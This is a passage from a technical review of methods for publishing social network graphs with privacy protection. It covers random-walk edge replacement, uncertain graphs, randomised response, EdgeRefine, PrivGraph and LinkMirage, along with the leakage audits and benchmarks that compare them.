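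As walks get longer, the expected number of links between two people approaches $d_i d_j / 2m$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their degrees and $m$ is the number of edges. The released graph then preserves little besides people's degrees.

Mittal and colleagues tested the protection on an artificial network of 500 nodes, with an attacker who knew every link except one. At $t=2$ the attacker could identify 30% of links with certainty and gave 40% a probability below 10%. At $t=5$ every link had a probability below 1%, and 70% were below 0.1%. But even 0.1% is a 120-fold increase over the 0.0008% an attacker would start with if the missing link were equally likely to be in any of roughly 120,000 places.

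They also tested a weaker attacker on a graph of 43,953 Facebook users who had interacted with one another. This attacker knew only the graph's density and how easily a random walk in the released graph led from one person to another. The probability was below 10% for 80% of links at $t=2$ and for 95% at $t=3$. An attacker who used more of the evidence could do better.

Longer walks make the graph less useful. At $t=5$ the Facebook communities were still visible, but as $t$ rose towards 20 the graph began to look random. In a system that routes messages through friends where possible, the chance that everyone on a route was trustworthy fell from 11.0% on the original graph to 10.1% at $t=5$ and 9.6% at $t=10$. It was 7.5% without using friendships, so the graph at $t=10$ still provided 60% of the benefit of using them. Software for detecting fake accounts worked slightly better on the changed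 graph, because it could reach honest users with walks a third to a half as long.

Mittal and colleagues also state that everyone's expected degree stays the same, but Nguyen and colleagues found an error in this result. It holds only if the owner keeps each new link with probability 1/2. But the published method always keeps each person's first new link, so that people with few friends do not lose all their links. In the experiments, the degrees were still nearly identical to the originals.

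The method has no privacy budget. The owner sets one walk length for the whole graph, and the resulting protection varies from link to link.

### Publishing probabilities instead of edges

*Injecting Uncertainty in Graphs for Identity Obfuscation* (Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues, 2012) proposes publishing an uncertain graph, which gives a probability for each possible edge. The data owner can lower an edge's probability from 1 to, say, 0.7 instead of deleting it. Boldi and colleagues argue that such partial changes can hide people's identities with less damage to the graph than adding and deleting whole edges.

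Their example has four people, here called W, X, Y and Z, with the friendships WX, WY, WZ and YZ. The owner publishes probabilities of 0.7 for WX, 0.9 for WY, 0.8 for WZ, 0.8 for XY and 0.1 for XZ, and drops YZ. An attacker who knows a target's true degree can calculate how likely each node is to have that degree, and then how likely each is to be the target:

| Node (true degree) | Target has degree 1 | Target has degree 2 | Target has degree 3 |
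|---|---|---|---|
| W (3) | 6% | 23% | 90% |
| X (1) | 24% | 31% | 10% |
| Y (2) | 18% | 41% | 0% |
| Z (2) | 51% | 5% | 0% |
| Entropy in bits | 1.69 | 1.74 | 0.47 |

Entropy measures the attacker's uncertainty. If the attacker assigns probability $y_v$ to node $v$, the entropy is $-\sum_v y_v \log_2 y_v$, which equals $\log_2 k$ when $k$ nodes are equally likely. A person counts as hidden among $k$ if the entropy is at least $\log_2 k$. For $k=3$ the threshold is 1.58 bits, so X, Y and Z are hidden and W is not.

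In Boldi and colleagues' $(k,\varepsilon)$-obfuscation, $\varepsilon$ is the share of people whom the owner may leave unprotected (25% in the example), not a privacy budget. They allow exceptions because hiding the most popular accounts is hopeless. The entropy condition also doesn't limit the probability of the attacker's best guess to $1/k$. An attacker looking for someone of degree 1 gives Z a 51% chance of being that person, although the guess is wrong.

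On three large networks, the method preserved more utility than random additions and deletions at the same level of obfuscation. However, the algorithm looks for the least noise that meets the condition, which can make the obfuscation trivial to reverse. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the noise parameter in the original experiments went as low as $10^{-8}$. Real edges then have probabilities close to 1 and false ones close to 0, so an attacker can recover the true graph by rounding. Publishing a graph drawn at random from these probabilities does not help much, because it will contain almost every real edge. Nguyen and colleagues' own method moves probability to nearby pairs and makes people's degrees as variable as possible without changing their expected values.

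*An Uncertain Graph Method Based on Node Random Response* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies randomised response before assigning probabilities and offers a proof of differential privacy. To preserve more of the graph's structure, the method divides the graph into parts and modifies only some of the parts with many links. A real link in any other part can enter the release unchanged, so the guarantee for the whole graph depends on the noise and on how the method divides the graph and selects the parts to modify.

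### Thinning out the false edges

Flipping makes sparse graphs dense, but an owner can discard most of the visible edges afterwards. LapGraph controls the total number of edges. Hidano and Murakami (2022), in *Degree-Preserving Randomized Response for Graph Neural Networks under Local Differential Privacy*, instead control the number of edges each person has. Users randomise their own lists of friends, then keep each visible link with a probability that brings the expected number back to about their true degree. They calculate this probability from a noisy version of their degree, so this step is private too.

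In the 10,000-person network used earlier to illustrate flipping, someone with ten friends has about 77 visible links at $\varepsilon=5$. Keeping each with probability 10/77 leaves ten on average, but only 1.3 of them are real. After thinning, someone with 500 friends has about 443 real links and 57 false ones. These figures ignore the part of the budget spent on the degree. Thinning therefore restores degrees without making individual links more reliable, and the reliable links mostly belong to people with many friends.

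The guarantee is weaker when links run both ways, because B and C each report on their friendship. If both use a budget of $\varepsilon$, their link has a total budget of $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker who is initially 50% sure the link exists could then become 88% sure, instead of 73%.

### EdgeRefine

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeRefine*, try to keep the most believable edges instead of a random selection. The owner flips edges by randomised response and sends the noisy graph to a server, which then works as follows:

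1. The server calculates the Jaccard score of every pair of nodes in the noisy graph and sorts the pairs into groups with similar scores.
2. It gives each pair an estimated probability, equal to the share of pairs in its group that have a visible edge.
3. It sets the size of the final graph to $K = kE$ edges, where $E$ is the original number and $k$ is a chosen fraction.
4. It takes $\rho K$ of these from the highest-ranked visible edges and the rest from the highest-ranked pairs without one, where $\rho = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

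The quantity $\rho$ is the probability that randomised response reports a pair truthfully, although Ding and colleagues describe it as the theoretical share of true edges. On the citation graph Cora at $\varepsilon=2$, $\rho$ is 88%, but only about 1% of the visible edges are real.

With a GAT, accuracy was about 90% on ACM, a graph of publications, and about 75% on Cora, for every $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 3.5. Most of the other private methods stayed below 40% on Cora. But the default $k$ of 0.01 leaves Cora with 52 edges for 2,708 papers. At least 2,604 papers have no links, so the model has to classify them by their own features.

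Keeping many more edges made the results worse. The next table gives accuracy on Cora at $\varepsilon=2$. GIN is a GNN that adds up the neighbours' numbers instead of averaging them.

| $k$ | Edges in the final graph | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 26 | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| 0.01 | 52 | 75.1% | 70.4% |
| 0.1 | 527 | 71.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.5 | 2,639 | 66.5% | 56.2% |

In a longer series of tests, the GAT's accuracy on Cora was highest at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the strongest privacy setting, and did not improve as $\varepsilon$ rose to 9. If the edges were helping, accuracy should have risen as the noise weakened. The estimated probabilities also contained little information at $\varepsilon=0.5$, since their average error was 0.378, almost exactly what the server would get by giving every pair the flip probability.

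Ding and colleagues did not report results for a model that uses only features, the comparison Wu and colleagues used to judge whether a private GNN was worth having. EdgeRefine may be just a slow way to train such a model. Its graphs are a poor record of who is linked to whom, since the AUC for predicting links on Cora fell from 0.952 to between 0.59 and 0.68.

The evidence of resistance to reconstruction is also weaker than it seems. Ding and colleagues ran an attack called GRAND and divided its total error by the error from giving every pair the graph's average density. They took scores above 1 as a sign of strong resistance. The score was between 1.94 and 2.00 on Cora, and fell from 1.61 to 1.14 on a graph of products bought together as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.5 to 3.5. But in a sparse graph, an attacker who guessed that there were no edges would score about 0.5, so a score of 2 means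 roughly four errors per real edge. An attacker could get that score by finding every real edge along with four times as many false ones.

The attack also started from the final graph, which has almost no edges. But the server, the suspected attacker, has the noisy graph too. At $\varepsilon=3.5$, that graph contains about 97% of Cora's real edges, mixed with about 107,000 false ones.

Edge differential privacy covers anything the server computes from the noisy graph alone. But step 3 also uses the exact number of original edges, which can't be computed from the noisy graph. With $k=0.01$, an original graph with 5,300 edges gives a final graph with 53 edges, while one with 5,299 gives 52. An attacker who knew all the other edges could therefore tell for certain whether the remaining edge existed. The owner could fix this by sending a noisy count.

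### Rebuilding the graph from its communities

*PrivGraph* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the nodes into communities in a differentially private way, makes noisy counts of the links within and between communities, and builds a new graph from these counts. This avoids adding noise to individual pairs of nodes.

Adding noise to link counts can lose much less accuracy than randomly flipping individual pairs, because each count combines many pairs. Suppose two communities have 1,000 people each, with links between 20% of pairs within each community and 2% of pairs across them. There are about 99,900 links in each community and 20,000 between them. If the communities are already fixed, adding or removing one link changes one of these counts by 1, so at $\varepsilon=1$ Laplace noise with an average size of 1 is enough. Randomly flipping pairs at the same $\varepsilon$ would add about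 107,000 false links inside each community.

The drawback is that the new graph no longer shows who is friends with whom. In the simplest version, any two members of the same community get a link with probability 20%, whether or not they were friends. Such a graph suits questions about the network as a whole. Yuan and colleagues tested PrivGraph on six real datasets. One use they demonstrate is choosing the people best placed to spread a message.

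### Measuring the leakage

Degree-preserving randomised response and PrivGraph come with a claimed privacy budget that an auditor can check. So does EdgeRefine, apart from the problem with its edge count. Random-walk replacement and Boldi and colleagues' uncertain graphs have no claimed budget to check.

In their September 2026 audit of randomised response and PrivGraph, Fatima and colleagues tested 30 edges per network, using 10,000 releases made with each edge and 10,000 made without it. One attacker used the edge itself, and two used only its surroundings. The researchers trained each attacker on 60% of the releases, chose its cut-off on another 20%, and tested it on the rest.

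If an attacker says "present" in a share $T$ of the releases that had the edge and a share $F$ of those that did not, the privacy loss is at least

$$\max\left\{ \ln\frac{T}{F},\; \ln\frac{1-F}{1-T} \right\}$$

With randomised response at $\varepsilon=1$, the edge is visible in 73.1% of the first group and 26.9% of the second, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is exactly 1. Fatima and colleagues report a lower bound that allows for chance, so their figures are slightly lower. The table gives the averages for the karate club network.

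| $\varepsilon$ | Randomised response: edge itself | PrivGraph: edge itself | PrivGraph: surroundings, statistics | PrivGraph: surroundings, GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 6.30 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The measured loss for randomised response followed $\varepsilon$ closely until it reached 6.30, the highest value measurable with 2,000 test releases per group. PrivGraph leaked much less, but some information about the edge remained in the part of the graph around it, and the GNN detected more of this information than the standard statistics did. On the email network, randomised response behaved the same way, while PrivGraph showed no leakage.

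A good trade-off requires similarity to the original graph as well as low leakage, and Fatima and colleagues measured both. On the karate network, randomised response scored 0.70 for similarity at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where it flips 47.5% of pairs and the output is almost pure noise. PrivGraph never scored above 0.71, even at $\varepsilon=15$, so its leakage may have been low because it preserved little of the graph. It did somewhat better on the email network, scoring between 0.93 and 0.95, against 0.92 for near-pure noise.

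### Releasing the graph more than once

The audit covered single releases, but social networks change and owners may want to publish updates. Fresh noise each time lets an attacker average it away. At $\varepsilon=1$, randomised response reports the truth about BC with probability 73%. If the friendship stays the same and the owner publishes five independent releases, an attacker can go with the majority:

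| Releases | Majority is correct | Total budget | Highest possible confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 82% | 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 11 | 95% | 11 | 99.998% |
| 21 | 99% | 21 | over 99.9999% |

The budgets of independent releases add up. The total describes the worst case, in which every release agrees, and this happens 21% of the time with five releases. To keep the total at 1, the owner would have to use $\varepsilon=0.2$ for each of the five releases, flipping 45% of pairs each time. The majority would then be right only 59% of the time, but each release would be nearly useless by itself.

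In a sparse network, a majority vote across releases flags far more unlinked pairs than linked ones, even with a 1% error rate. The attacker can instead count how many more releases show a link than omit it. Each additional release in this lead multiplies the odds that the link is real by $e$. If one pair in 1,000 is linked, a lead of seven makes the odds about even. A real link gains an average lead of 0.46 per release, so it typically reaches seven after 15 releases.

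### Reusing the noise

An owner can prevent averaging by drawing the noise once and storing it, because an attacker learns nothing new from another copy of the same noisy graph. But reusing the noise reveals changes in the original graph. Suppose the owner flips the same pairs in every release. If B and C become friends between two releases, the entry for BC changes, while the entries for unchanged pairs stay the same. An attacker who compares the releases knows for certain that the relationship changed, and is unsure only whether it began or ended.

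In *LinkMirage*, Liu and Mittal reuse noise for whole communities instead of single pairs. The owner divides the first graph into communities and applies random-walk replacement within each. When links are added or deleted, the owner updates only the communities around them. Communities that have stayed nearly the same keep their old false links, and the owner draws new ones for those that have changed. The owner also redraws the connections between two communities unless both are unchanged. An attacker can see that a community has changed but not which friendship caused the change.

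With LinkMirage, an attacker still gets a fresh sample whenever a community changes, but far fewer samples than independent releases would provide. Liu and Mittal tested the method on nine Facebook snapshots and 84 Google+ snapshots, the last of which had 29 million users and 948 million links. On Google+ with $t=2$, an attacker who collected every link from every release would eventually see 97% of the pairs that a two-step walk could join if the releases were independent, but 43% with LinkMirage. The benefit depends on how stable the graph is. Only 45% of links carried over from one Facebook snapshot to the next, and the benefit was larger in a version where 80% did.

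Making random changes within communities also preserves those communities better. On a Facebook snapshot with a modularity of 0.488, LinkMirage kept it at 0.487 with $t=20$, while random-walk replacement over the whole graph reduced it to 0.415. LinkMirage preserved finer structure less well. On Google+, the clustering coefficient fell from 0.26 to 0.18 at $t=5$ and to 0.01 at $t=20$.

LinkMirage has no privacy budget either. Liu and Mittal compare their privacy measures with differential privacy, but they do not limit the total leakage over time. Their analysis shows that an attacker's uncertainty can only shrink as releases accumulate.

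## Utility loss when several methods run on the same graphs

Utility losses reported in separate papers are hard to compare, because each paper uses its own graphs, privacy settings and measures. *PGB* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16 papers on private graph generators. Their privacy budgets ranged from 0.01 to 2,000, only three came with source code, and each used only some of the 15 utility measures found across the set. PGB is one of three benchmarks that instead run many methods under the same conditions.

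### Three benchmarks

*SecGraph* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2015), the oldest of the three studies, tested 11 methods, including random edge additions and deletions, k-degree anonymity, k-automorphism, k-isomorphism, random-walk replacement and several differentially private generators. PGB covers six generators that offer edge differential privacy. In *SoK*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) took the role of a social-network analyst in two scenarios, one protecting edges and the other nodes.

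| | SecGraph | PGB | Edge scenario | Node scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 11 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Graphs | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Most nodes in a graph | 63,700 | 22,687 | 58,228 | 58,228 |
| Most edges in a graph | 820,000 | 250,278 | 289,003 | 289,003 |
| Privacy settings | Close to those in the original papers | 6 values of $\varepsilon$, 0.1 to 10 | 12 values of $\varepsilon$, 0.5 to 20 | 12 values of $\varepsilon$, 0.5 to 20 |
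| Utility measures | 19 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Attacks | 15 | None | 2 | 1 |

SecGraph's measures include 12 graph statistics and seven applications, such as finding influential people, routing messages securely and detecting fake accounts. Ji and colleagues found that the methods preserved the statistics better than the applications, and that every method damaged at least one application. Each method was also vulnerable to at least one of the 15 re-identification attacks. No attack was best in every case, but attacks that used the structure of the whole graph were less affected when some of the attacker's starting matches were wrong.

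SecGraph's settings follow the original papers, so the methods did not all protect the graphs equally strongly. A method could preserve a graph well because its usual setting makes few changes to the graph. *Quantifying Graph Anonymity, Utility, and De-anonymity* (2018) extends SecGraph and derives formulas that relate anonymity, utility and the success of re-identification.

### The best generator depends on the graph and the budget

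The six generators in PGB summarise a graph in different ways. TmF works much like LapGraph. DP-dK and DGG start from noisy degrees, PrivGraph from communities, and PrivHRG from a hierarchy of nested groups. PrivSKG fits a model that builds a large graph by repeating a small pattern.

Liu and colleagues ran each combination ten times and counted how often each generator came closest to the original. The next table totals these wins over the six real graphs, with 90 comparisons at each $\varepsilon$. Tied generators each get a win. The last two columns show the computing resources each generator used on Gnutella, a file-sharing network with 22,687 nodes.

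| Generator | Wins at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Wins at $\varepsilon=1$ | Wins at $\varepsilon=10$ | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGG | 27 | 22 | 16 | 4 seconds | 7.9 GB |
| TmF | 25 | 23 | 45 | 11 minutes | 3.9 GB |
| DP-dK | 21 | 19 | 19 | 5 seconds | 7.8 GB |
| PrivSKG | 12 | 16 | 7 | 6.3 hours | 4.6 GB |
| PrivHRG | 9 | 7 | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| PrivGraph | 8 | 15 | 10 | 46 seconds | 1.5 GB |

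DGG does well under strong privacy because many of the measures depend on degrees, which it can summarise with little noise. TmF outperforms it at $\varepsilon=10$, where TmF can keep many of the real edges.

Counting the measures each method wins doesn't show how close the other methods came. On a graph of Wikipedia votes, PrivGraph won six of the 15 measures at $\varepsilon=5$ but only one at $\varepsilon=10$. TmF improved faster as the noise weakened, going from four wins to 11, and PrivGraph's graphs probably did not get worse.

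A method can also win while preserving little of the original graph. The totals above leave out two artificial graphs, one of which has 10,000 nodes linked at random. TmF won 14 of the 15 measures on that graph at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where fewer than 0.6% of its published edges would be real on average. Strong noise makes TmF's output close to a random graph, so it resembles an original that was also random.

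The comparison also favours DP-dK and PrivSKG, whose privacy guarantee may fail with a small probability $\delta$. Liu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01, although they write that it should preferably be below $1/n$ for a graph of $n$ users, which is 0.00004 for Gnutella.

### Good on one measure, bad on another

DP-dK usually had the lowest error of the six methods on the degree distribution but the highest on the diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between two nodes. Graphs with the same degree distribution can have different diameters.

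The edge scenario produced more such reversals. It includes TmF and PrivGraph, which are also in PGB, and six other generators. DPGGAN and DPGVAE train neural networks with added noise, while CAGMDP and TriCycLe also protect the nodes' attributes. In LDPGen, people add noise to their own data before sending it. DER allows for edges that depend on one another. The graphs come from Facebook, the music site LastFM, the programming site GitHub and the location-sharing site Brightkite.

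| Generator | Preserves well | Preserves badly |
|---|---|---|
| LDPGen | Ranking of people by PageRank | Density at small $\varepsilon$ |
| TmF | Density and clustering | Degree distribution at small $\varepsilon$ |
| PrivGraph | Spread of influence at small $\varepsilon$ | Degree distribution at small $\varepsilon$ |
| CAGMDP, TriCycLe | Clustering and betweenness | GNN accuracy |
| DPGGAN, DPGVAE | Density | Path lengths on the larger graphs |

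LDPGen ranked people almost perfectly at moderate and large $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 0.75 it added so many false edges to the GitHub and Brightkite graphs that D'Silva and colleagues could not finish simulating how a message would spread through them.

The right density was not enough to make those simulations accurate either. TmF published about the right number of edges, but its error in the spread of influence was high, probably because it changed which people were on the paths that carry messages. DPGGAN and DPGVAE also had the right density, but they made paths too long on the larger graphs, so messages spread less than they should have.

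Most of the eight generators preserved degrees and average path lengths reasonably well. Clustering was generally closer to the original on the larger graphs. A graph can score well on density or degree and still produce large errors in a study of disease spread, so an owner who knows that researchers will do such a study should test that task directly.

### Communities

The eight generators preserved community structure least well. All of them produced graphs with lower modularity than the originals, so the communities were less distinct. D'Silva and colleagues also ran the same community-detection program on the original and released graphs and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement. Most generators scored close to 0 at every $\varepsilon$, but TmF and, on the Facebook graph, DER scored higher at moderate to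 large $\varepsilon$.

PGB seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues report that DP-dK and PrivSKG preserved communities very well on most graphs, and their graphs included the same Facebook network of 4,039 users. But they measured agreement by normalised mutual information, which does not correct for chance. Suppose the six-person graph has the communities ABCD and EF, and a program run on the released graph puts each person in a separate community. That division contains no information about who belongs together. Its adjusted Rand index is 0, but its normalised mutual information, in a common version of the formula, is 0.52.

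The high scores in PGB may therefore come partly from chance agreement. DP-dK's scores are especially doubtful because the degree counts it starts from do not record which people belong to the same community.

### GNN accuracy

To measure the effect on GNNs, D'Silva and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on each released graph and tested it on the same nodes or pairs as a model trained on the original graph. Errors were generally low for both node classification and link prediction. CAGMDP and TriCycLe did worse because they also add noise to the attributes that the GCN uses as features.

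The node classification results are weak evidence that the released edges were useful. The F1 score on the original graph was only 0.24 for LastFM (five classes) and 0.62 for GitHub (two classes), so it could not drop far. A comparison with a features-only model, like the one Wu and colleagues used with LinkTeller, would show whether the edges helped at all.

D'Silva and colleagues point out that a link prediction score measures both utility and leakage, because if a model trained on the released graph predicts the original links accurately, the release has failed to hide them. PPGSL avoids some of this conflict by hiding only the links the owner has marked.

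### What the attacks on the edge-private graphs show

In the edge scenario, the attacker has the released graph and knows which node in it corresponds to each original node. D'Silva and colleagues tested two attacks on the Facebook graph at $\varepsilon = 1$, 3 and 9. Link prediction was right about 60% of the time for every generator and budget. This is within the guarantee, which at $\varepsilon = 1$ allows an attacker who starts from 50% to reach 73%.

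The other attack was GRAND, the reconstruction attack that Ding and colleagues ran on EdgeRefine. For a guess in which each pair is either linked or not, its error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{pairs on which the guess and the original differ}}{\text{edges in the original}}}$$

The released graphs had errors of 134% to 278%, which GRAND reduced to about 79% in every case. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that all the generators are vulnerable because differential privacy treats edges as independent, while the attack uses wider patterns that survive the noise.

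The scores may have another explanation. A guess with no edges has an error of 100%, so every released graph did worse than that. If two graphs have the same number of edges and share a fraction $s$ of them, the error is $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. For a random graph as dense as the Facebook network, $s$ is about 1.1% and the error is 140.7%. DPGVAE and DPGGAN scored between 140.6% and 140.7% at all three budgets, so their graphs shared about as many edges with the original as a random graph would. Their graphs did not preserve the original's communities either, yet GRAND did as well on them as on the others.

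Part of GRAND's success may therefore not depend on the released graphs. Running GRAND on an unrelated random graph of the same density would show how large that part is.

TmF's error of 136.4% at $\varepsilon = 9$ is also puzzling. It implies that the released and original graphs shared about 7% of their edges, but the calculation used earlier for LapGraph gives about 95%. Either this version of TmF adds far more noise than it needs to, or the comparison matched the wrong nodes.

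### Protecting nodes costs much more

The node scenario tested four methods meant to provide node differential privacy. Two of them, $\pi_v$ and $\pi_e$, had much larger errors than the others on every measure, including the number of nodes. D'Silva and colleagues show why this is unavoidable for $\pi_v$, which removes a fraction $p$ of the $n$ nodes and then adds new ones with random links. A second setting, $q$, controls how many it adds. The guarantee requires

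$$p + \frac{(1-p)\,2^n}{1-q} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Since $1-q$ is less than 1, dropping it only makes the left side smaller. Rearranging then gives

$$1-p \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{2^n-1}$$

The method may therefore keep only a tiny fraction of the nodes in any graph of realistic size. Even with 200 nodes and a budget of 100, which offers practically no privacy, the fraction is below $2 \times 10^{-17}$. The released graph is random. The other method, $\pi_e$, removes most of the edges before adding random ones.

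PrivCom keeps all the nodes but adds a huge number of edges. In a re-identification test on the Facebook graph, about 50% of the original edges mapped to an edge in PrivCom's graph, compared with about 0.3% for PrivDPR. D'Silva and colleagues interpret this as weaker protection, although they note that PrivCom's density probably inflates the figure. Density may explain all of it, because a related score in the same test implies that PrivCom's graph links about half of all pairs. Matching people at random would then also give about 50%.

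PrivDPR preserved most properties better than the other methods did, and D'Silva and colleagues call it state of the art for graphs that are small enough. However, its published code failed their privacy audit, so its higher utility may come partly from adding too little noise.

### Time, memory and untested cases

Some methods need too much time or memory for their utility to be measured. D'Silva and colleagues had a 64-core machine with 500 GB of memory and two graphics cards with 48 GB each, but they still rejected one generator because its running time grows with $n^7$, which means about $10^{25}$ steps for the 4,039 Facebook users. They rejected another because its own developers could not get it to train properly with the privacy noise, and two more because they could not obtain the code. PrivCom was fast enough only for the two smallest graphs, and graphics card memory limits the size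 of graph that PrivDPR can handle.

In PGB, PrivSKG took 13 hours on the random graph of 10,000 nodes. Most of the other generators store an entry for every pair of nodes, so their memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. At that rate, for a million nodes, DGG would need about 15 terabytes of memory and TmF would take about two weeks. These figures are for particular implementations, and a version designed for sparse graphs could use less memory and time.

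None of the three benchmarks includes a graph with a million edges. Liu and Mittal tested LinkMirage on a far larger Google+ graph but did not run the other benchmark methods on it. Large networks are usually sparser, which makes flipping edges more damaging, so rankings from graphs of a few thousand users may not hold for a large platform.

The benchmarks also don't test learned defences such as PPGSL or methods designed around node injection, which are two of the main approaches to structural defence. An owner choosing between fake nodes, learned edge changes and random flipping therefore has no common test of all three. SecGraph and the two scenarios use existing attacks without adapting them to each defence.
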